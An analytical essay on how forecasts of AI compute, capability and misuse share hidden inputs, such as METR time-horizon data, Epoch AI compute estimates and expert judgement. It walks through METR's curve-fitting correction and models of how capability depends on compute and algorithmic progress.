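# Hidden dependencies between linked AI forecasts of compute, capability and misuse

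## What links forecasts of compute, capability and misuse

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly answer one of three questions: how much computing power developers will use, what their systems will be able to do, and how often people will use those systems to do harm. More computing power yields more capable systems, and a more capable system can be more help to a criminal. Forecasters often take their numbers from the same source, so when forecasts of all three kinds point to the same few years, the agreement may not confirm them, though readers will naturally assume it does.

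Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Forecasters usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The research institute Epoch AI expects, in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing. The trend in question appears in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026): training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. At that pace a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years, so the forecast is essentially the past carried forward. (The same page gives 2.5x a year for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. "Compute growth" can mean either figure, and it pays to check which.)

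Developers also find better training methods, so a fixed level of performance takes less compute each year. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress and state it as a multiple. At 3x a year, a result that took three units of compute last year takes one now. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from algorithmic progress. Thomas Kwa used these quantities to forecast capability in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. In his model, compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and algorithmic efficiency initially grows 5x a year, so effective compute initially grows 13x a year. The share of AI research work that systems can automate rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve, passing 99% in 2032 in the median simulation.

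Many capability forecasts use a different measure, the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a 50% horizon of 4 minutes, meaning that it succeeds roughly half the time on software tasks that take a professional about 4 minutes.

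In its study of misuse, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The increase depends on a belief about uplift, meaning how much access to an AI system raises a person's or group's success at a task. Trials can measure uplift at least partly. In a trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with language models and the internet completed three core virology-related laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, so the trial found no significant uplift from the models of mid-2025.

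### Causal links and hidden dependencies

Forecasters have good reason to assume that more compute produces better models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models on one broad knowledge benchmark, allowing for release date and developer. Ten times the compute was associated with an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. They attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Their data stop in March 2025, and a single benchmark doesn't measure capability in general.

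Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this causal link into an equation:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own projection of its compute moves the forecast date for a 50% time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033.

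A hidden dependency is an unstated shared input, method or judgement that makes the errors of two forecasts move together. It differs from a causal link, in which a change in one thing produces a change in another, as when a developer builds a larger data centre and the added compute raises capability. If Epoch instead found a mistake in its records and lowered its estimate of compute growth, AI systems would be no less capable, but every forecaster who relied on the estimate would have to revise their forecast.

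A forecast can get the causal link right without showing that it shares inputs with other forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues openly state that they take past compute from OpenAI's tax filings and from Epoch, and past time horizons from METR. But a reader can't learn from their equation how many other forecasts draw on Epoch. Kwa's does, since he chose his near-term compute growth to be consistent with Epoch's estimates. The two forecasts have different equations and different authors, and both give dates in the early 2030s, so a reader may well treat them as independent evidence. The dependency only shows when someone compares their inputs.

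Causal links also pass on errors. A capability forecast that uses a mistaken compute forecast will be mistaken too. But these links are explicit, so readers know to expect such errors.

### Four sources of hidden dependency

Shared data are the easiest dependency to spot. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) relies mainly on Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models to forecast how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP through 2028. Epoch AI uses the same dataset to estimate that training runs will reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If Epoch AI has missed an important model, both analyses lack it. Capability forecasts also share a source, METR's time-horizon measurements. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute calls these measurements "very load bearing" in people's thinking about timelines, economic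 effects and risk.

Forecasters can also reuse a parameter value long after anyone has checked the data behind it. Kwa describes his values as "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents one of those other models, the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters to Kwa's eight. With one author's median values, it forecasts a "superhuman coder", a system far more productive than a developer's best programmers, in December 2031. Kwa's forecast of 2032 is close to that date, though for a different milestone, and he concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

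That is a fair conclusion about the equations, but we can infer little from it about the compute series, because METR's simpler model approximates the AI Futures Model's series after 2030, and Kwa specifies it as a single path while giving most other parameters a range. The series also matters to the forecast. When the AI Futures Model lowered its projections of compute and research staff, its forecast date became about a year later.

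Forecasters may use different numbers and still share a form of model. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper from outside the forecasting literature, contains a projection of AI capabilities to the end of 2030. Its authors took the 80% time horizons of ten GPT models, converted them to logarithms and fitted a straight line, which amounts to assuming exponential growth. The AI Futures authors also start from an exponential extrapolation of METR's graph, though they go on to bend it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows that the assumption is optional. Its authors fitted a sigmoid to METR's data:

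h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d the model's release date, σ the S-shaped logistic function, and γ a ceiling that the horizon approaches but never passes. Far below the ceiling, this curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so early data can't show which of the two the horizon follows.

So far the exponential has held up. METR added points to its graph until May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise the way METR estimates the horizons, don't dispute that they have grown exponentially. Forecasts for later years depend heavily on the choice of curve. One of the AI Futures authors reports that replacing his preferred faster-than-exponential curve with a plain exponential, with everything else fixed, moves full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034. Growth in compute could also slow. By Epoch AI's estimate, longer training runs have supplied about a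 third of that growth since 2018, and their contribution ends once runs stop getting longer. Forecasts that extended the same exponential trend would then all be too early.

Expert judgement is the hardest shared input to detect, because there is no dataset to trace. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the damage from cyberattacks as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per success. A panel of nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI changes these factors in one of the paper's nine scenarios, and language models playing experts made the estimates for the other eight. If a panel reads too much into benchmark scores, it will overestimate several factors at once, and multiplying them compounds the error.

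The same is true of the epidemic forecasts. The people who estimated the risk for 2028 also estimated when AI would match the top virologists. Most of them said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Their confidence in the 0.3% estimate presumably rested partly on that mistaken date, so their capability forecast could not have served as an outside check on their misuse forecast.

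Separate forecasts can rely on the same company's plans. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites OpenAI's internal forecast of its data-centre capacity and estimates that growth will slow from 3x a year to about 2.5x, if "low double-digit" gigawatts means 12 by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's projections are too optimistic, both analyses' estimates will be too high. Forecasters also read one another's forecasts. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites experiments in which people who saw other group members' predictions gave more similar answers, and the group could become less accurate.

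### Random error and shared bias

All this matters because of what averaging can and can't do. Write the error of forecast *i* as

eᵢ = b + uᵢ

where b is an error common to all the forecasts and uᵢ is whatever went wrong in that one alone. In the average of n forecasts, the separate errors tend to cancel. If they are independent, with a typical size of s, what remains of them is about s/√n. The common part b remains whole.

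Suppose a capability will arrive in 2032, and three forecasters all rely on the same estimate of compute growth, which is too high and makes each of them two years early. All three forecast 2030, so their average is also two years early. Errors of their own might then move one forecast a year later and another a year earlier, giving 2031, 2029 and 2030. The average is still 2030, and the spread makes the forecasts look more independent than they are.

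More forecasts barely help. With a shared bias of 2 years and separate errors of typically 1.5 years, the root-mean-square error of a single forecast is 2.5 years. For an average of three it is about 2.2, and for an average of a hundred it is 2.0. (The effective number of forecasts, the count of fully independent ones that would carry as much information, can be far smaller than the number published.)

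Nor does anyone have to reason badly for this to happen. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, works with a setting in which each judge sensibly combines information that everybody has with a private signal:

fⱼ = (1 − w)s + wtⱼ

Here s is now the estimate that the common information supports, tⱼ is judge j's own evidence, and w is the weight that private evidence should get. In a large crowd the private errors cancel, and the average is off by (1 − w) times the error in s. If w is 0.25 and s is 2 years early, the crowd's average is 1.5 years early, however many judges there are.

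The laboratory trial is a real case of forecasters erring in the same direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out: superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), biosecurity experts and virologists. The median predicted success rate for the group with language models was 27%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest with 16%, and virologists were furthest off with 40%. The trial was small, and the percentages imply only four or five successes in each group, but chance doesn't explain a gap that large. Taking the median of 77 answers didn't remove the error, because most of the answers were too high. Parry and colleagues can't say for certain what the forecasters had in common, but part of it was probably too much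 faith in novices, since the median for the internet-only group was also too high, at 12%.

### Why forecasters share inputs

Forecasters mostly can't collect their own data. To measure one time horizon, METR needs a suite of tasks (228 in the current version) and has to time skilled engineers on most of them. The cost rises steeply as the tasks get longer. One AI Futures author says he is "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's trend, but he still uses it as the best single source available. A forecaster would gain little by switching to a worse source just to be independent.

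Common inputs also make disagreements between forecasts easier to explain. When two forecasts start from the same measurements but end in different years, the difference must come from the modelling or the remaining assumptions. AI Futures could trace such a difference between its model and its own earlier one because the two shared data. The earlier model's median trajectory reached a superhuman coder about five years sooner. AI Futures attributes roughly two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on AI research, and about one each to revised parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and counting the compute that experiments need.

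## Tracing each forecast back to its inputs

AI Futures could explain the gap between its two models because it had built both of them. An outside auditor has to work out the inputs from whatever the forecasters have published. The auditor takes one forecast at a time and lists every number and modelling choice in it, such as the shape of a curve or the year in which a trend begins. The auditor then traces each number back to whoever first measured it and records the source, version and date. Some numbers turn out to come from a guess or another forecast. These need to be marked separately so that a guess copied by five forecasters is counted only once.

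The paper by Whitfill and colleagues shows how quickly the list of inputs grows. They took past time horizons from METR's original study, which used a suite of 170 tasks. The version matters because METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated its results, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. Their figures for past compute took more steps. They began with OpenAI's spending and converted dollars into FLOP, which they say required guesswork about the chips OpenAI used, their prices and how busy they were. Their forecast of future compute relies on OpenAI's own projections, as reported by the news site The Information. It also assumes that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

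The auditor should check each forecast itself before adding an entry to the table, because other people's descriptions can mislead. For example, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls Kwa's model a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which relies on time horizons. An auditor who read only that description would wrongly list time horizons as an input to Kwa's model. Kwa removed them because he thinks the measure is too poorly defined to settle whether growth is faster than exponential.

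The table below covers seven forecasts, including those by Kwa and by Whitfill and colleagues. Two more come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to forecast when coding will be fully automated. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, adds two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. The remaining three are blog posts. *METR Time Horizons* infers from METR's latest growth rate that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything people can, may be about three years away. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, starts from METR's 2019–2025 trend, which implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* combines METR's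 2025 doubling time, about 3.5 months, with demonstrations its author had seen.

| Forecast | METR time horizons | Epoch AI data | AI Futures Model | Company figures | Guesses and impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | first suite | past compute | | OpenAI's tax filings and projections | chip types, prices, utilisation |
| Kwa for METR, February 2026 | possibly, through other models | near-term compute growth | compute after 2030, overall structure | | most parameters |
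| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | second suite | | same model | Anthropic's revenue | horizon needed to automate coding |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026 | one of three methods | capability index | same model | Anthropic's staff surveys and revenue | current speed-up and its growth |
| *METR Time Horizons* | second suite | | | | |
| *I underestimated AI capabilities again* | 2019–2025 trend | | | | |
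| Redwood Research | 2025 doubling time | | | | impressions of demonstrations |

A blank means that a link is unconfirmed, though one may still exist. The column to look for is the one with many entries, which here is METR's, because six of the seven forecasts use its time horizons directly. Kwa's entry remains "possibly" because he doesn't say which of his values came from which model. The two AI Futures rows are editions of one model, so the seven publications represent fewer than seven models.

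The seven forecasts aren't a random sample. All of them concern software or AI research, where METR's data are the obvious place to start. For contrast, an auditor could add a row for *GATE* (2025), an economic model that starts with investment and calculates how much effective compute it buys. Its parameters would need the same tracing before anyone called it independent.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

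Many of the forecasts rest on one column of numbers produced by METR. METR gives each AI system about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and scores several attempts at each task as pass or fail. It measures a task's length by paying skilled people to do it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length. Estimates are most common for long tasks. In the new suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

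METR then fits a curve to each system's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task of length t, and σ is the logistic function again. The fit estimates the 50% time horizon, h, and the slope, β, which sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. Tasks come in families of similar problems, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

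The horizon at any other success rate follows from the same two numbers:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The formula then gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

The 50% and 80% horizons aren't separate measurements, so two forecasters who use different ones still depend on the same curve. This helps with a puzzle in METR's results. Ududec asks why the trend has almost the same slope at both success rates when 80% seems a much harder standard. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, so if β is about the same for every system, the two trends have to run in parallel.

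### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code didn't look for the curve that fitted best. It maximised

10 × (fit to the data) − β²

and so gave up a little accuracy to keep the slope small. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and often add one on purpose, to stop a model from chasing noise. Here it was a mistake, and it made every curve slightly too shallow. (The penalty is still in the code, but METR has raised the 10 to 100,000, which leaves it with no practical effect.)

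A curve that is too shallow overstates the 50% time horizons of strong systems and understates those of weak ones. Suppose a strong system passes 80% of one-hour tasks and the true slope of its curve is 0.7. The curve then reaches 50% at 7.2 hours. With a slope of 0.6 and the same one-hour success rate, it reaches 50% at 10.1 hours. For a weak system that passes 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change in slope moves the 50% point from 8.3 minutes to 6.0. This example exaggerates the effect for clarity. In METR's data, the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

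Because the strong systems are also the recent ones, the mistake raised the late end of the trend and lowered the early end. Forecasters who extrapolated the trend therefore started from too high a level and used too fast a growth rate.

The fix had a different effect on horizons at 80% success. The penalty had lowered almost every system's 80% horizon, most of all for older systems, so the fix raised the 80% figures but slowed their growth. AI Futures states its threshold for automating coding as an 80% horizon, so the headline cut of 20% isn't the number that matters for its model. An auditor who recorded the input only as "METR time horizons" would miss this difference.

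A 20% cut in the time horizon removes log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 doublings, or about 29 days of progress at METR's doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The error also affects the estimated growth rate. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 8.2 times in two years. If 0.32 of those doublings were an artefact, the true doubling time is about 93 days. For a forecast that needs ten more doublings, or a horizon about a thousand times longer, the slower rate adds another five weeks. The total is roughly two months, which is small in a field where forecasts commonly differ by years, so a shared input can be wrong and have very little effect.

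The change of task suite in January had a larger effect on the growth rate, though nobody called it a mistake. On the new suite, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time fell from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024, and from 165 to 131 for the period since 2023. Since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. Two forecasters could both fit METR's data since 2024 and get doubling times 20 days apart because one used the older file.

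The correction hasn't visibly slowed the measured trend. Poleg, who charts METR's published results, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall, using data up to April 2026. Those figures include newer models, so they don't isolate the effect of the correction.

### What else moves the estimate

Finding one mistake made METR look for others. The table converts what it found into days of progress, again at 89 days per doubling.

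| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Days of progress |
|---|---|---|
| The regularisation mistake | up to 20% lower when fixed | 29 |
| Noise in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, with 0–60% possible | 46 |
| Choice of curve | up to 35% lower | 55 |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | 66 |
| Mix of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | 89 |

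The logistic curve is oddly sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts that a strong system will almost never fail them, so when one does, the whole curve has to flatten to fit the result. METR tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. METR tried about a dozen other methods, and a logistic curve with a single slope for all systems was the best at predicting results on task families it hadn't seen. Some of the alternatives doubled the 80% horizon, so the choice of curve matters more for AI Futures than the table suggests.

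About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could train on them. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. If so, a handful of tasks can move the leading model's horizon by hours.

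The task lengths are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest task lengths are likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are, and this inflates the time horizons of the strongest systems.

These effects overlap, so the figures in the last column can't be added together. When METR both allowed for noise and left out the public tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure. That reduction is only 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half months of growth. But most of the adjustments lower the estimates for recent models more than those for older ones, which suggests that growth since 2024 has been somewhat slower than published. An error in the growth rate has a larger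 effect the further a forecaster extends the trend.

The problem gets worse near the top of the suite, which contains no task longer than 30 hours. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The warning dates from May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A forecast that takes newer models' results at face value uses the least reliable part of the data.

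### Who revised their forecasts

Of the seven forecasts, only the AI Futures one is known to have changed after the regularisation fix, and the fix isn't among the reasons given. In April the forecasters switched to METR's second suite and added three new models. One forecaster shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and another to 4.5. The first also cut the 80% horizon that he thinks automated coding requires from three years to one. Their median dates for automating coding moved about a year and a half earlier. The update doesn't specify whether its figures date from before or after the correction, and either is possible because Opus 4.6 had been on METR's results page since 20 February. The difference hardly matters in practice, since 29 days is about 5% of the shift.

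Whitfill and colleagues' paper predates both the second suite and the correction. Their forecast uses the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth, so the mistake would have made the growth they forecast slightly too fast. Kwa published three weeks before the correction and used no horizon that needed correcting, but any value he took from a model fitted to METR's data would be slightly affected by the mistake.

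### Where the trail runs out

Some inputs aren't public. In the August update, one AI Futures author estimates that AI currently makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast. He cites an internal Anthropic survey that averaged 4x, a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, and researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole. An auditor can record Greenblatt's estimate but can't examine its basis. METR publishes its results and code, so anyone can refit its curves, but only METR can check the quality of most of the tasks.

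Judgement is even harder to trace. The same author puts the doubling time of the coding speed-up (the part above 1x) at 5 months. Anthropic's surveys had suggested about 3.5 months, but he chose a longer figure partly in deference to Greenblatt and a co-author. He finds it striking that the three methods, based on time horizons, speed-up and revenue, gave "basically the same answer, independently". He set the parameters before calculating the results, but he chose them for all three methods, and all three use the same model. Another co-author says nobody has updated that model's compute and staff series since December. The update concedes that its authors may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. An input table would list the three methods in different columns, which would make them look well separated.

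Kwa's note has a milder case. He gives a range for how large a gain in effective compute it takes to automate more of AI research, and adds that David Rein would set the lower end higher, which means slower automation. Rein is lead author on the paper describing HCAST, which supplies most of METR's tasks, and Kwa is lead author on METR's original study. Rein's opinion is worth having, but although Kwa's forecast deliberately leaves out time horizons, some of the same evidence may still have influenced it through Kwa and the people he consulted.

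Citations can also be circular. A forecaster who cites Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons* may appear to have a second source, but Epoch copies the numbers from METR. In a subtler example, Whitfill and colleagues work backwards from METR's horizons and Epoch's compute data to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year. They note that this closely matches earlier work by Ho and colleagues, several of whom also publish with Epoch. The match is weaker than it sounds, since the 95% interval for the 3.5x estimate runs from about 2x to 37x a year. If another forecaster treats the 3.5x as an outside estimate and combines it with METR's trend, that forecast will use METR's data twice.

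## Modelling how capability depends on compute

An input table lists the numbers a forecaster used but not how the forecaster combined them. Two people can use the same estimates of compute growth and algorithmic progress and still disagree by years about how much a compute slowdown would delay new capabilities, because only one of them expects algorithms to keep improving anyway.

Readers can't spot that disagreement if forecasters describe the link only in words. "More compute makes systems more capable" is consistent with a time horizon that doubles whenever compute doubles and with one that barely increases. Writing the link as an equation requires forecasters to give a number that others can check and to show what they assume will stay the same when compute changes.

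### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues build their forecast from two equations. The first is

Y = F(AC)

Y is METR's 50% time horizon in minutes, and C is training compute in FLOP. A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, so AC is effective compute. The function F turns effective compute into a time horizon, and the only assumption about F at this stage is that it is smooth.

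The second equation describes where better algorithms come from:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here t is time and E is experimental compute, which a developer uses to try out ideas before training the final model. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. This form is standard in the economics of research.

To get from these equations to a forecast, they first rewrite the top one in growth rates:

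growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The new symbol, γ, is roughly the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The second equation then supplies the growth of A. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, and at recent growth rates it gets most of the way there within months. Finally, they assume that developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. C and E then both grow as fast as the total, which gives

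growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly steady rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, which is the rule the forecast applies.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. They take λ/β to be about 0.95, from an estimate for OpenAI. Together, these values imply that the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute, which is reasonably close to their historical chart, where the two lines have nearly the same slope. The forecast takes the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth directly from the historical data rather than from these estimates. A mistake in METR's horizons or OpenAI's past compute would therefore change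 the forecast dates, but a mistake in λ or β wouldn't.

### What the test covers

Compute and the horizon rose together for six years, but this is weak evidence that compute drives the horizon, since a horizon that depended only on the date would have produced the same chart. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used model families, in which a developer trains models of several sizes with the same algorithms. This holds A fixed, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope, γ, in every family.

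They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which gave them 30 data points. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted a single slope to all of them. That slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

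The lines flattened a little at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the largest model had less data for its size than a developer would normally choose. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating the least compute that could have produced each model with an ideal balance of size and data, and the R² rose to 0.949.

That is decent support for the first equation, although two families aren't many. It provides no support for the second, because algorithms don't change within a family and so the test can't measure whether they improve faster when developers run more experiments. The R² would be just as high if algorithms improved at 3x a year regardless of compute, and in that case halving compute growth wouldn't halve horizon growth.

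Small departures from a straight line can also change the forecast a lot while barely changing R². When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, R² rose only slightly, to 0.972, but the delay that the slowdown causes in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

Some evidence also counts against steady growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and found that progress at the frontier sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. If capability growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth should have almost doubled at about the same time. The finding is tentative, because the paper's method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

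### What a slowdown does to the dates

OpenAI's projected compute follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. As a result, the one-month horizon at 50% reliability is forecast for 2033, four years later than the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is about seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because those horizons are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth still has to happen after compute slows. If the growth rate of horizons halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend puts at the start of 2029 slips by one year, because the remaining year of growth now takes two. A milestone due at the start of 2033 slips by five years, because the remaining five years of growth now take ten.

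All these dates assume that only compute limits research on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the improvements produce AI systems that are better at research, and progress accelerates without more compute. Their model would stop applying if that process began.

They also tried adding the labour of human researchers, L, by replacing E^λ in the second equation with

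(E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

where α is the weight on labour. With α at 0.67 and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, they calculate that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. (The exact cut depends on how fast compute was growing. At 3.6x a year, the same equation gives about 42%.) And if the developer hires more slowly at the same time, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both, the cut goes back to 50%.

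The result changes if AI systems do the research. Suppose L rises in proportion to A. Better algorithms then speed up the search for better algorithms, and progress accelerates by itself if α × λ/β is greater than 1. The figures above give 0.64, but they are too uncertain to rule out a value above 1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates of a closely related quantity, the returns to software research, and finds some above 1 and some below. Its author leans towards thinking compute will be a strong bottleneck.

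### One slowdown with two possible effects

A worked example shows how much depends on the second equation. If physical compute grows 3.6x a year and algorithms improve 3.0x, effective compute grows 10.8x a year. That is 1.03 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, with 0.56 from physical compute and 0.48 from algorithms. Halving the growth rate of physical compute would reduce it to 0.28 orders of magnitude, or 1.9x, a year.

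| | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 2.9 |
| Slowdown, algorithms independent of compute | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Slowdown, algorithms dependent on compute | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 5.8 |

If compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 3x a year in the independent case but would eventually stop growing in the dependent case.

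Both versions fit the past equally well, since compute has grown quickly throughout the period the data cover. A forecaster who enters compute growth and algorithmic progress as two separate numbers has effectively chosen the independent version, often without saying so. The forecast then appears to have two sources of growth, one of which would continue if the other stopped.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found experimental evidence for dependence. They trained small models with older and newer designs at a range of sizes. Most of the improvements they tested saved about the same fraction of compute at every size, and together these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, the usual design for language models before 2017, to transformers, which nearly all developers use today.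 The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of it to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more in larger training runs. A developer that had stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained perhaps 20x. On this account, much of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress comes from running a few old ideas on more compute, and it would fade as soon as training runs stopped growing.

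The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, the largest of which used about 10^18 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times less than a 2023 compute budget, according to Epoch AI. The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper, and Epoch AI's post still includes a gain of over 20,000x from an earlier version. Even so, I would not treat independence as the safe default when the main experimental evidence suggests dependence.

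### How fast algorithms improve

Current estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2x to 60x a year. The 3x figure that many forecasters use comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to progress of 2.8x a year. It considered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Post-training, which includes teaching models to reason before they answer, has since become a major source of improvement.

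The top of the range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, the post measures how fast the minimum training compute among models at that level fell between 2023 and 2025.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Range | What it covers |
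|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | | gain over LSTMs as compute grew, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | 1.5x–64x | pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 2x–37x | METR's time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1x–50x | combined benchmarks, frontier models |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x–50x | the author's best guess, with post-training |
| MIRI | 16x–60x | | catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

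Part of the spread comes from measuring different things. MIRI's 60x figure describes developers who are catching up, and they can train on the output of the model they are trying to match. The leading developer can't, so using 60x to forecast frontier capability would be a mistake. Estimates also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can improve 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% a year relative to ordinary transformers.

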